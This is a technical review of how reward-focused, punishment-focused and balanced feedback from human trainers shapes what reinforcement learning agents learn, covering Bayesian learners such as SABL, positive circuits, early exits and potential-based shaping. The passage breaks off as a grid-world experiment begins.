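# Reward-focused, punishment-focused and balanced feedback from human trainers to reinforcement learning agents

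## Theory for single decisions: what each signal tells the learner

Interactive shaping means teaching a learning agent, such as a robot or a game character, by watching it act and signalling approval or disapproval. The person who does this is the trainer. She can send an explicit signal, either a reward or a punishment, or she can stay silent after an action.

Trainers differ in which actions they respond to. A reward-focused trainer usually rewards correct actions and stays silent after wrong ones, while a punishment-focused trainer usually punishes wrong actions and stays silent after correct ones. A balanced trainer usually rewards correct actions and punishes wrong ones. In the extreme cases, a reward-only trainer never punishes and a punishment-only trainer never rewards. The choice of strategy can affect what the agent learns, how fast it learns and how many signals the trainer has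 to send.

### Four actions and a trainer who never errs

The three strategies already come apart in a very small case. An agent faces one situation with four possible actions, exactly one of them correct, and the trainer never misjudges. The agent is a numeric learner: it scores a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, keeps an average for each action, starts every average at zero, picks the highest and breaks ties at random. How many wrong actions does it take, on average, before it stops making mistakes? (The answers here come from simple counting, not from a published study.)

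Under balanced feedback, the agent makes 1.5 mistakes on average. It doesn't repeat a wrong action, because the action's value drops below zero, and it keeps choosing the correct action once that action's value rises to +1. The agent therefore tries the actions in random order until it finds the correct one, and on average half of the three wrong actions come before it.

Reward-only feedback doubles the average number of failures to three. A wrong action gets no feedback, so its average stays at zero, tied with the actions the agent has not tried, and the agent may well pick it again. Every attempt therefore has a one in four chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, and about one run in eighteen contains ten or more failures.

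Punishment-only feedback also leads to a mean of 3 wrong actions, but without the tail, because each punishment rules out an action for good. The correct action gets no feedback, so its value stays at zero, tied with the wrong actions not yet tried. The agent can therefore take the correct action and then switch to a wrong one, and it settles only after taking each of the three wrong actions once. For n actions, the mean number of wrong actions is (n − 1)/2 under balanced feedback and n − 1 under either one-sided strategy, which gives 9.5 and 19 for twenty actions.

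A learner that knows the trainer's strategy makes 1.5 mistakes in all three cases. It takes silence from a reward-only trainer as a "no" and drops the action, but takes silence from a punishment-only trainer as a "yes" and keeps the action. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), a survey, describes the same logic for explicit labels, where an agent given consistent feedback can keep the action that the trainer has confirmed and eliminate the wrong ones. Since the trainer behaves the same way with both learners, the numeric learner's extra mistakes under one-sided feedback come from how it handles silence.

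Part of the penalty also comes from starting the estimates at zero. Suppose the learner counts silence as a score of zero but estimates each action at +0.5 until its first score. Under a reward-only trainer, an unrewarded action then falls from 0.5 to 0, below the untried ones, and the mean drops back to 1.5. Starting at −0.5 does the same under a punishment-only trainer, because silence raises the correct action above the others. The initial estimate therefore acts as an implicit guess about the trainer's strategy, and a wrong guess can stop the agent from learning the correct action. If the estimates start at −0.5 and the trainer only gives rewards, the first wrong action receives silence and rises to 0, above every untried action, so the agent repeats it forever.

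### A trainer who errs and sometimes stays silent

Real trainers misjudge some actions and give no feedback on others. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built a probability model of such a trainer. In each training episode, the agent sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward, a punishment or no feedback. The action does not affect which situation comes next, which makes this a contextual bandit. The trainer has in mind a target policy with one correct action for each situation.

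After each action she goes through two steps. She judges whether the action matches the target, and gets this wrong with probability ε, the trainer error rate. Then she decides whether to signal. After an action that she judges correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise rewards it. After an action that she judges wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it. Multiplying out the two steps gives the model's three feedback equations, one to a row:

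| Response | Probability if the action is correct | Probability if the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− |

The two μ values represent the trainer's strategy. A trainer with both values at 0.1 is balanced and gives a signal after nearly every action. A trainer with μ+ at 0.1 and μ− at 0.9 is reward-focused, and one with those values swapped is punishment-focused. Loftin and colleagues call a trainer with two high values inactive and consider that strategy impractical.

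The strength of a response as evidence depends on the ratio between the two columns. For a reward the ratio is (1 − ε)/ε, because the factor containing μ+ cancels. For a punishment it is ε/(1 − ε). An explicit signal therefore carries the same weight whichever strategy the trainer follows, and only the meaning of silence depends on the strategy. Silence has a ratio of 1, and so gives the learner no evidence, exactly when μ+ and μ− are equal or ε is 0.5, which means that the trainer's judgements are no better than chance. When one μ is 0 and the other is 1, silence carries as much weight as the signal it replaces. Reward-only and punishment-only trainers then convey the same information as fully balanced trainers, even if they make errors, which extends the result of the four-action example to fallible trainers.

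*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed an earlier method, Advise, which leaves silence out and also treats feedback as a label on an action, not as a quantity to maximise. Advise has two parameters: C is the probability that a label is consistent with the best policy, and L is the probability that the trainer gives a label. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels that an action has received. If only one action is correct, the probability that it is action a is proportional to C raised to the Δ of a, times (1 − C) raised to the sum of the Δ values of all the other actions. The model of Loftin and colleagues gives the same answer when C is 1 − ε and both μ values are 1 − L. In this respect Advise is the special case of a balanced trainer, because L is the same after right and wrong actions, so a missing label gives no information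 about whether the action was right.

The idea that feedback is information about a policy has lasted. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive shaping is the recognition that human feedback is not a task reward.

### Updating on a known strategy

*A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) introduced Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), which turns the three equations into a learning rule. For every situation, the learner stores its current probability that each action is the trainer's target, starting with equal probabilities. In each episode it observes the situation, takes the action with the highest probability and waits for the trainer's response. It then multiplies each available action's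 probability by the chance of that response if that action were the target. This chance comes from the "correct" column for the action just taken and from the "wrong" column for all the others. Finally, the learner rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

SABL's stored probabilities summarize everything relevant from earlier episodes, so it doesn't need to keep a record of the episodes themselves. If the trainer sends several signals in one episode, SABL uses only the last one, so she can correct an accidental signal.

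One update shows the size of the effects. Take four equally likely actions and ε = 0.05, with strategy parameters of 0.1 and 0.9 as above. A reward is then nineteen times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, and direct calculation gives:

| Response to the chosen action | Belief in the chosen action | Belief in each other action |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Reward, any strategy | 0.86 | 0.05 |
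| Punishment, any strategy | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Silence, reward-focused trainer | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Silence, punishment-focused trainer | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Silence, evenly balanced trainer | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A reward multiplies the odds that the chosen action is correct by 19, and a punishment divides them by 19, yet the reward changes the learner's belief much more. This is because a reward nearly identifies the correct action, whereas a punishment rules out one action and leaves three. With only two actions the asymmetry disappears, since punishing one is equivalent to rewarding the other. At a higher error rate of ε = 0.2, the factor falls from 19 to 4, and a reward raises the probability that the chosen action is correct to only 0.57.

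Silence is weaker evidence than a signal here because the trainer sometimes departs from her usual habit. Silence from the punishment-focused trainer multiplies the odds that the action is correct by about 6, while a reward multiplies them by 19. A second silence after the same action raises the learner's belief that it is correct to 0.93. Silence can also be informative when the trainer is balanced, which Loftin and colleagues define as signaling more than half the time after both correct and wrong actions. A trainer who punishes 95% of the actions she judges wrong and rewards 60% of those she judges correct is balanced by this definition, but her silence still raises the belief that the chosen action is correct from 0.25 to 0.65.

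Of the two numeric learners that Loftin and colleagues used for comparison, one ignores silent episodes, following TAMER, a system that learns to predict a person's feedback, and the other scores them as zero, following a chat agent named COBOT. They also considered scoring silence as positive under a punishment-focused trainer, but found a problem with averaging the scores. If silence scores +0.5, a correct action that once earned +1 and then meets silence sees its average fall to 0.75, then 0.67, and on towards 0.5, so a wrong action with a single mistaken reward would overtake it. SABL avoids this because its belief accumulates, so each further silence strengthens the case for the action.

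SABL interprets silence correctly only if it assumes the right trainer strategy. If it assumes a punishment-focused trainer when she is reward-focused, a wrong action usually meets silence, which SABL treats as evidence that the action is correct. It raises its belief in that action to 0.67, picks it again and usually meets silence again. Occasional punishment does not correct the error, because with the parameters above, 86% of wrong actions meet silence and fewer than 10% meet punishment, so the evidence for the wrong action grows on average with every visit. The first action that the agent happens to try therefore tends to become permanent. Assuming a balanced trainer is more cautious, because the learner then ignores silence, which loses any information it carries but avoids misinterpreting it. Loftin and colleagues found both effects in simulation.

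### When the learner must guess the strategy

Trainers rarely state their μ values, but an experimenter can set them through instructions. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, told some participants that the agent would take silence as approval and others that it would take silence as a sign that it could have done better. Loftin and colleagues instead extended SABL to infer the trainer's strategy from the feedback itself, and called the result Inferring SABL (I-SABL).

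The learner can infer the trainer's strategy from situations in which explicit signals have already revealed the correct action. If the trainer has mostly given explicit feedback after correct actions there and stayed silent after wrong ones, she is probably reward-focused, and her silence elsewhere probably means "wrong". Suppose a learner considers the balanced, reward-focused and punishment-focused trainers of the example equally likely, and knows the correct action in one situation. If it receives a reward for that action and later silence for a wrong one, just these two episodes raise its belief that the trainer is reward-focused from one third to 0.88. If it then receives silence in a new situation where four actions are equally likely to be correct, its belief that the chosen action is correct falls to 0.06, almost as low as the 0.05 of a learner that knew the strategy from the start.

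I-SABL has to solve the harder problem in which neither the policy nor the strategy is known. It looks for the policy that makes the whole training history most likely after averaging over all possible strategies, with every pair of μ values equally probable beforehand. Checking each policy in turn soon becomes impractical, as twelve situations with four actions each allow nearly 17 million policies. I-SABL therefore uses expectation maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and improving the main guess:

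1. Start from a random policy as a provisional guess of what the trainer wants.
2. Treat that guess as true, and work out how well each pair of μ values between 0 and 1 would explain the history of rewards, punishments and silences.
3. Use those weights to calculate how much one silence counts for or against an action.
4. In each situation choose the action with the highest score, which gives a new policy, and return to step 2 until the policy stops changing.

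After each new episode the procedure starts afresh with the longer history. The score in step 4 takes a simple form:

score of action a = α × (rewards for a − punishments for a) + β × (silences after a)

Here α is ln[(1 − ε)/ε] and β is the logarithm of the ratio for silence, ln{[(1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−] / [εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−]}, averaged over the μ values in proportion to how well they explain the history. (The published formula multiplies both by a common factor, which does not affect the choice.) At ε = 0.05, each reward adds 2.94 to the total and each punishment subtracts 2.94. Each silence subtracts about 1.8 if the learner is sure it has the reward-focused trainer in the example, adds about 1.8 if it is sure it has the punishment-focused one, and has no effect if the history fits both equally well.

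The learner cannot start this process from silence alone. If the trainer has always stayed silent after an action, that history fits a correct action and a punishment-focused trainer exactly as well as a wrong action and a reward-focused trainer. The formula is symmetrical between these explanations, so from a random start the procedure will settle on whichever one its first guess favours. The learner needs explicit signals to distinguish them, so I-SABL's advantage over SABL should appear late in training, once it has received enough of those signals.

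### What each strategy costs in signals

The strategies differ sharply in how many signals they require, and the difference grows as the agent improves. In the example with four actions and a trainer who never errs, suppose the situation comes up 100 times and the learner knows the trainer's strategy. A fully balanced trainer sends 100 signals. A reward-only trainer sends 98.5 on average, one for each correct action. A punishment-only trainer sends 1.5 on average, and none after the learner has found the correct action.

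The gap is smaller when the trainer sometimes makes mistakes, but it remains. The next table uses the same parameters as before. "Evidence" is the average change in the natural logarithm of the odds that the chosen action is the target, for a learner that knows the trainer's strategy. One explicit reward adds 2.94.

| Trainer | Evidence from a correct action | Evidence from a wrong action | Signals per 100 correct actions | Signals per 100 wrong actions |
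|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2.4 | −2.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Reward-focused | +2.2 | −1.7 | 86 | 14 |
| Punishment-focused | +1.7 | −2.2 | 14 | 86 |

Balanced feedback gives the learner modestly more evidence per action than either alternative. A reward-focused trainer gives stronger evidence about correct actions, and a punishment-focused trainer gives stronger evidence about wrong ones. The two trainers differ far more in how many signals they send than in how much evidence they provide. Once the agent acts correctly nearly all the time, the punishment-focused trainer sends about a sixth as many signals as the reward-focused one but still provides three quarters as much evidence per action. Loftin and colleagues say their simulated punishment-focused trainers needed so few signals because a better agent receives fewer punishments, and a learner that takes the resulting silence as approval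 loses nothing by it.

A punishment-focused trainer sends fewer signals than a reward-focused one only once the agent is right more than half the time. An agent that chooses among four actions at random is wrong three times in four, and at that stage the punishment-focused trainer sends 68 signals per 100 actions against 32 for the reward-focused one. In a task with many possible actions, or one that the agent never masters, the punishment-focused trainer can send more signals throughout. Any reduction in mistakes also depends on the learner, since a numeric learner under punishment-only feedback still has to try every wrong action once. Silence is evidence only if the trainer has judged the action and chosen not to respond, so a punishment-focused trainer who presses fewer keys still has to watch almost as closely.

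### Where the assumptions strain

That last condition can easily fail. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) points to methods that explicitly allow for a trainer who may not be paying attention. The model of Loftin and colleagues can account for random lapses if both μ values are raised. If the punishment-focused trainer looks away 30% of the time and the learner allows for this, her silence raises the estimated probability that an action is correct from 0.25 to 0.43, instead of to 0.67. A trainer who leaves the room poses a different problem, because every later action is followed by silence. An agent that assumes a reward-focused strategy then begins to doubt the correct actions it has learned. An agent that assumes a punishment-focused strategy becomes more confident in whatever it is doing, including its mistakes. This seems the worse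 failure, because nothing in the agent's behaviour would reveal it.

The assumption of one correct action per situation can be harmless even when it is false. If a trainer would reward either of two actions out of four, SABL settles on whichever earns a reward first, and underrating the other does not hurt its performance. Griffith and colleagues also give a formula for cases where any number of actions may be correct. It calculates the probability that an action is correct from that action's labels alone, so with C at 0.95, one "right" label raises that action from 0.5 to 0.95 and leaves the rest at 0.5.

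Problems arise when trainers differ over which good actions to approve. *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (Sahni, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of teacher: one who praises every optimal action, one who praises a single optimal action and criticises the rest even when they are just as good, and one who gradually favours the optimal actions that the agent has tried most. In *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues asked ten graduate students about two equally short routes through a grid, one of them lined with pits. Six preferred the safer route and four had no preference, so even this small sample shows that trainers of the same task can differ over which actions are "correct".

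SABL uses a single error rate, ε, for both kinds of misjudgement, so one punishment exactly cancels one reward. Sahni and colleagues gave their learner separate probabilities for praise (0.7 after an optimal action, 0.2 after any other) and criticism (0.3 and 0.6). Praise then multiplies the odds that the action was optimal by 3.5, while criticism only halves them. SABL also treats errors as independent, but Cederborg and colleagues observe that a person who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Three mistaken rewards for one action would raise SABL's belief that it is correct from 0.25 to above 0.999. If all three come from the same misunderstanding, they should count as one, which would raise the belief only to 0.86.

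The weakest assumption is probably that trainers follow a fixed strategy, in which their response depends only on the current situation and action. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) reports an experiment with a virtual dog whose moves the researchers had programmed in advance, so that the final episode began with the same step but the dog's earlier behavior differed. Feedback on that step tended to be positive if the dog had behaved badly before and negative otherwise. Trainers can evidently use a reward to mean "better than last time", but SABL would count it as nineteen-to-one evidence that the action is the target. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, also concludes that people's teaching is more accurately described by feedback that depends on the agent's current policy.

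An anonymous reviewer of *Policy Shaping*, in comments published by NeurIPS, raised a related worry from animal training. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for coming near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. At each new stage, she deliberately stops rewarding the previous action. Suppose she rewards "go near" ten times and then stays silent to prompt the next step. SABL, configured for a reward-focused trainer with the parameters used above, would try something else only after seventeen silences.

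Tapering causes the opposite problem. A reward-focused trainer rewards a correct action once, sees that the agent has understood, and stops giving feedback. SABL's belief in that action falls from 0.86 to 0.51 after the first silence and to 0.14 after the second. Each rival action is then at 0.29, so the agent abandons the correct one. A numeric learner that ignores silence would have kept choosing the correct action. Some trainers in the studies by Loftin and colleagues changed strategy partway through a session. The researchers note that their model has no explicit term for such a change, though it could be extended to include one.

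SABL deliberately ignores the magnitude of feedback. A numeric learner can score "Great!" above "good" and add up five rewards for a single action, while SABL treats all signals as the same size and keeps only the last. Loftin and colleagues concede that emphasis could be useful if it reflected the trainer's certainty, since a trainer is unlikely to press the wrong button five times by accident. But they doubt that it reliably does, because a burst of signals might express frustration or a view of the agent's overall performance. Ignoring magnitude also makes early mistakes easier to correct, because the trainer does not have to outweigh the accumulated earlier rewards.

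Timing errors do more harm to a strategy-aware learner than to one that ignores silence. If a reward arrives one action late, both kinds of learner credit the wrong action. With a reward-focused trainer, the strategy-aware learner also takes the silence after the correct action as a "no", so the same delay misleads it twice. Griffith and colleagues left matching signals to actions for later work. Loftin and colleagues suggest a remedy from related research, a weighted average of feedback over a longer period. That would help with late rewards and punishments, but it is less clear how to apply it to silence, because silence has no arrival time for the learner to adjust.

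## Theory for tasks with many steps: when the sum of signals changes the goal

The theory so far covers tasks in which an action does not affect the next situation. In most tasks worth teaching, it does, and a standard reinforcement learning agent then chooses actions by their return, the total of all the signals it expects from now on. In this total, a signal k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1. The trainer means a +1 as a comment on one step, but the agent also adds it to the return, so it may find a way of collecting +1s that the trainer never intended.

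This concerns numeric learners only, since a strategy-aware learner such as SABL has no total to inflate.

### Adding a constant to every reward

In a continuing task, which never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every action in every situation by c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and c at 1, every value rises by 100. The ranking of the actions doesn't change, so the best policy stays the same.

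In an episodic task, the sum stops at the final state. With T steps left, the constant adds c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) to the agent's return, or cT if γ is 1, and T depends on what the agent does. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that a large enough positive constant makes the agent prolong the episode, and a large enough negative one makes it end the episode as quickly as possible. The constant is harmless only if every episode has the same length whatever the agent does.

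The three feedback strategies differ by exactly such a constant. A reward-only trainer gives +1 for an action she judges correct and 0 for one she judges wrong. A punishment-only trainer gives 0 and −1. The gap is 1 after every action, including the ones she misjudges. A fully balanced trainer's +1 and −1 are the reward-only signals doubled and then lowered by 1, and doubling never changes a ranking. In a continuing task all three therefore define the same best policy, while in an episodic task they need not. (The argument assumes that the agent scores silence as zero. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, built agents that do this, since each step carries a label of zero until a signal arrives.)

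*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) presents it as a general fact that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but the best policy can change when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) restricts constant shifts to continuing tasks because they change the underlying problem in episodic ones.

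*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tests for algorithms that learn from human guidance, demonstrates this with a very small task. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state and end the episode early. In one version every reward is +1, so staying is best, and in the other every reward is −1, so leaving is best. An algorithm that wrongly assigns a negative reward to every state still does well on the second version, so testing on that version alone can miss the error.

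### Positive circuits

Take a corridor with the goal at one end and the agent three steps away from it. Steps towards the goal are correct, steps back are wrong, the trainer never errs, and γ is 0.99. (The corridor's figures come from direct arithmetic, not from a published study.)

Suppose a reward-only trainer gives +1 for each step forward and stays silent after each step back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking three steps to the goal earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² ≈ 2.97, and then the episode ends. Stepping forward and back forever earns +1 on every second step, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50. So the agent never finishes, even though the trainer rewarded only correct actions. If she also gives −1 for each step back, the loop is worth only 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − … = 1/1.99, or about 0.5, and the agent walks to the goal.

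The next table adds the punishment-only trainer and a continuing version of the task, in which the agent returns to its starting point each time it reaches the goal.

| Trainer | Forward and back for ever | Reach the goal once, episode ends | Reach the goal again and again, continuing task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-only | 50.25 | 2.97 | 100 |
| Balanced | 0.50 | 2.97 | 100 |
| Punishment-only | −49.75 | 0 | 0 |

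Moving from the reward-only trainer to the punishment-only one lowers the values of the loop and of endless success by 100 each, as the constant-shift result implies, but lowers the value of a single success by only 2.97.

Knox and Stone call a loop in which the agent receives more reward than punishment a positive circuit. In their example, the circuit gives an average reward of 0.5 per step, for a discounted return of about 50 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 the return is infinite, so no finite reward for reaching the goal can outweigh it. At γ = 0.99 a large enough reward could, but in the corridor the reward for the last step would have to be about 50 instead of 1.

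A trainer who also punishes can still create the problem. One step from the goal, the corridor agent prefers to turn round unless the trainer punishes steps back at least 97% as often as she rewards steps forward. If she rewards 90% of forward steps and punishes 80% of backward ones, she counts as balanced under the definition of Loftin and colleagues, but her agent never finishes. Since people tend to reward more than they punish, Knox and Stone expected positive circuits to be common and doubted that a trainer could naturally avoid creating them. Their tests with human trainers supported the prediction.

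The classic case used a programmed reward, not a human trainer. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), as quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

### Early exits

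With punishment-only feedback, every loop adds to the agent's total punishment, so in the corridor the agent goes straight to the goal. This kind of feedback becomes dangerous when the episode can end in more than one way and the trainer makes mistakes.

Suppose the goal is ten steps away and a harmful exit is two steps away, with no discounting. The trainer punishes a wrong step with probability 1 − e and a correct step with probability e, where e is her error rate. On average, the agent receives 10e punishments on the route to the goal and 2(1 − e) on the route to the exit. The exit is therefore the better choice for the agent when e is above 1/6. At e = 0.2, the agent can expect 2.0 punishments on the way to the goal and 1.6 on the way to the exit. The trainer is four times as likely to punish a step towards the exit as a step towards the goal, but the agent still takes the exit because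 that route is so much shorter.

If a trainer only punishes, with the goal n steps away and an exit m steps away, the exit gives the agent a higher total once her error rate exceeds m/(n + m). This threshold is much lower for long tasks. With the exit two steps away, it is 17% for a goal ten steps away and 2% for a goal 100 steps away. A fully balanced trainer avoids this problem at any error rate below one half, because her signals add up to a positive total on the way to the goal and a negative one on the way to the exit. Occasional rewards also help a punishment-focused trainer. If she signals after 90% of the actions she judges wrong and 10% of those she judges correct, the threshold rises to 23% for the ten-step goal and about 12% for the hundred-step goal.

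An agent's designer could go further and make every signal negative, which would eliminate positive circuits. Knox and Stone considered this but rejected it because it assumes that every final state is a goal. If each step earns a reward of −1, the agent will prefer an exit two steps away to a goal ten steps away, so the trainer can no longer decide which endings are desirable.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports both failures. The agents learned from demonstrations, and their reward came from a model that rated how closely their behaviour matched the demonstrator's. When the reward was always positive, the agents failed in every environment and the episodes always ran to the time limit. When it was always negative, they did well as long as completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When an episode could end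 in several ways, always-negative rewards led to shorter episodes but fewer successes than rewards that could take either sign. These results are relevant here because the agents were maximising a sum of rewards, even though the rewards did not come from a person.

### How the sign of feedback affects exploration

Even when two strategies define the same best policy, the agent may find it much sooner under one than the other. When estimates start at zero, as in the four-action example, reward leads the agent back to states it has already visited, while punishment makes unvisited states more attractive.

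Knox and Stone suspect that the first effect can trap an agent near its starting point. The problem is worst for algorithms that mainly update the values of nearby states, as many common ones do. Each rewarded visit makes the nearby states look better, so the agent stays, and distant states keep their initial value of zero. The trainer cannot help, because she can only give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent has to reach the goal before it can learn the values that would lead it there.

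The size of the effect follows from the constant-shift result. Switching from reward-only to punishment-only feedback in a continuing task with γ at 0.99 lowers all true values by 100, while the estimates still start at zero. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proves that an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then behaves exactly as if it had kept the old signals and started every estimate at 100. The agent's choices must depend only on the differences between its estimates, which is true of nearly all the usual agents.

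Wiewiora notes that when the initial estimates are too low, the time an agent needs to reach a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic estimates of this kind and predictable actions, the growth is only polynomial. In *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) proved that penalising every action is enough to make such a search tractable.

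More recent evidence supports this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained an agent to tune the settings of an optimisation algorithm and added constants of ±1, ±3 and ±5 to its reward. The positive constants always led to worse results, and learning failed completely on problems above size 50, while negative constants did better. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exploration, because a run presumably ends when the algorithm finds the optimum, so a positive constant may also have rewarded the agent for slow runs.

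More exploration has both benefits and drawbacks for a human trainer. Knox and Stone warn that a very optimistic agent would spend a long time doing things that contradict the trainer's feedback, so it would look unresponsive and the trainer would become frustrated and tired. They suggest mild optimism, or starting the estimates at a guess of the average reward, but did not test either.

### Discounting more heavily

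The simplest remedy is to lower γ. At γ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate signal, so it has no incentive to loop or exit early. An intermediate value may still be too high. Under reward-only feedback, the corridor agent turns back at the last step whenever γ is above about 0.62.

Designers of agents that learn from people had mostly chosen low discount factors before anyone explained why. Knox and Stone found values between 0 and 0.9 in nearly all earlier work, whereas tasks with programmed rewards rarely use less than 0.9. The one apparent exception used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of its value.

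*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes a related remedy for agents that learn from people's preferences between stretches of behaviour. Such preferences leave an arbitrary constant in the learned scores, and this constant can determine whether ending the task looks desirable. The agent avoids the problem if it picks the action with the highest score in each situation instead of summing the scores.

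The drawback of a low γ is that the trainer has to guide every step. At γ = 0.7, a reward that arrives on the tenth step counts for 4% of its value, so rewarding the goal alone teaches the agent almost nothing about how to get there. The trainer can then convey which actions to take, but not the goal they serve. With γ near 1, a penalty of 1 for every step before the goal would fully describe the task. The agent could work out the route itself, possibly find a better one than the trainer knew, and find another if someone blocked the first.

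### Treating the task as continuing

Knox and Stone's other remedy keeps γ high and removes the ending. When the agent reaches a final state, it experiences a move back to the start, and later rewards count towards the value of its earlier actions. Reaching the goal therefore no longer cuts off future reward. In the corridor under reward-only feedback, repeatedly reaching the goal is worth 100 and the loop is still worth only 50, so the agent finishes.

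The agent also has less reason to take the early exit. If both endings lead back to the start, the best route is the one with less punishment per step on average. That average is e on the way to the goal and 1 − e on the way to the exit, so the goal is the better choice whenever the trainer is right more than half the time. The critical error rate therefore rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proposes a different conversion, in which the task's end is followed by infinitely many steps with zero reward. This fixes the arbitrary constant in scores learned from preferences. It would not help in the corridor, because the extra zeros add nothing to the total. A final state that gave a reward of about 0.5 per step forever would be enough to draw the reward-only agent to the goal. Knox and Stone mention positive rewards like this but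 did not test them directly, and a designer who set the reward too high for every final state would again send the agent to the nearest one.

A continuing framing also has drawbacks. Values become large while the differences between actions stay small. In the continuing corridor under reward-only feedback, a step forward is worth 100 and a step back 99, so a modest error in the estimates can reverse the agent's choice. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* describes earlier work in which a widely used deep learning algorithm performed poorly on two small continuing tasks when γ was large or all rewards shared an offset. Reward centering, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward, removes most of the offset. The agent may still fail to explore, and Knox and Stone's tests with human trainers suggest this is a serious limitation in larger tasks.

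### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its best policy. Their answer was to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and to pay the agent for changes in potential. A move from s to s′ earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task's own reward. They proved that any potential is safe, and that any other kind of extra reward, apart from rescaling the original, can spoil the best policy in some task.

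This is because the added rewards cancel. Over n steps, the potentials of all the states in between drop out, leaving γ^n times the potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The agent can't keep accumulating added reward by going around a loop, because it loses whatever it gained when it returns to a state with lower potential. Klassen gives an example without discounting, in which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. A bonus of 3 for moves in the right direction makes a round trip worth +1, so going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the potential rises by 3 with each move in the right direction, a move in the wrong direction also loses 3, and the round trip is worth −2, as it was without the bonus.

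Balanced feedback comes close to this. If the potential is minus the number of steps to the goal and γ is 1, the formula gives +1 for every step toward the goal and −1 for every step away from it. A trainer who punishes steps away as reliably as she rewards steps toward the goal is therefore giving roughly potential-based signals. A reward-only trainer is not, because she leaves the steps away unpunished.

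*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that when an episode ends in a state with nonzero potential, the leftover term can change the best policy. The standard correction sets the potential of every final state to zero. De Asis and colleagues use it to make reward centering safe in episodic tasks. Subtracting b from every reward corresponds to a potential of b/(1 − γ), so the correction subtracts b/(1 − γ) instead of b on the step into a final state. With b at 1 and γ at 0.99, that step loses 100, the discounted total of losing 1 on that step and on every later step forever.

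This guarantee is of limited use in interactive shaping. Potential-based signals preserve the ranking defined by the task's own reward, but when a trainer teaches the whole task, her signals are the only reward. In the corridor with γ at 0.99 and the same distance-based potential, the agent gets exactly 3 from the shaping signals whether it finishes or walks back and forth for ever. Without a separate task reward, it would have no reason to prefer either. The correction used by De Asis and colleagues has the same limit. It preserves the ranking of policies, so if a trainer's signals already make the loop worth more than the goal, the corrected signals will too.

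## Experiments with simulated trainers

A simulated trainer is a program that watches an agent act and responds according to fixed rules. Comparing human trainers who reward with those who punish also means comparing different people, whereas an experimenter can set a simulated trainer's strategy and error rate and change either while holding the other constant. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives similar reasons for using simulated users: they allow quick, repeatable tests with controlled parameters.

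### Three strategies in a grid world

Loftin and colleagues compared the three strategies directly in a 15 × 15 grid with two types of obstacle. The task was to reach one of 48 possible goals and avoid neither, one or both types of obstacle, which gives 48 × 4 = 192 candidate policies. The grid itself gave no reward or penalty, so the agent could learn the task only from the simulated trainer's feedback.

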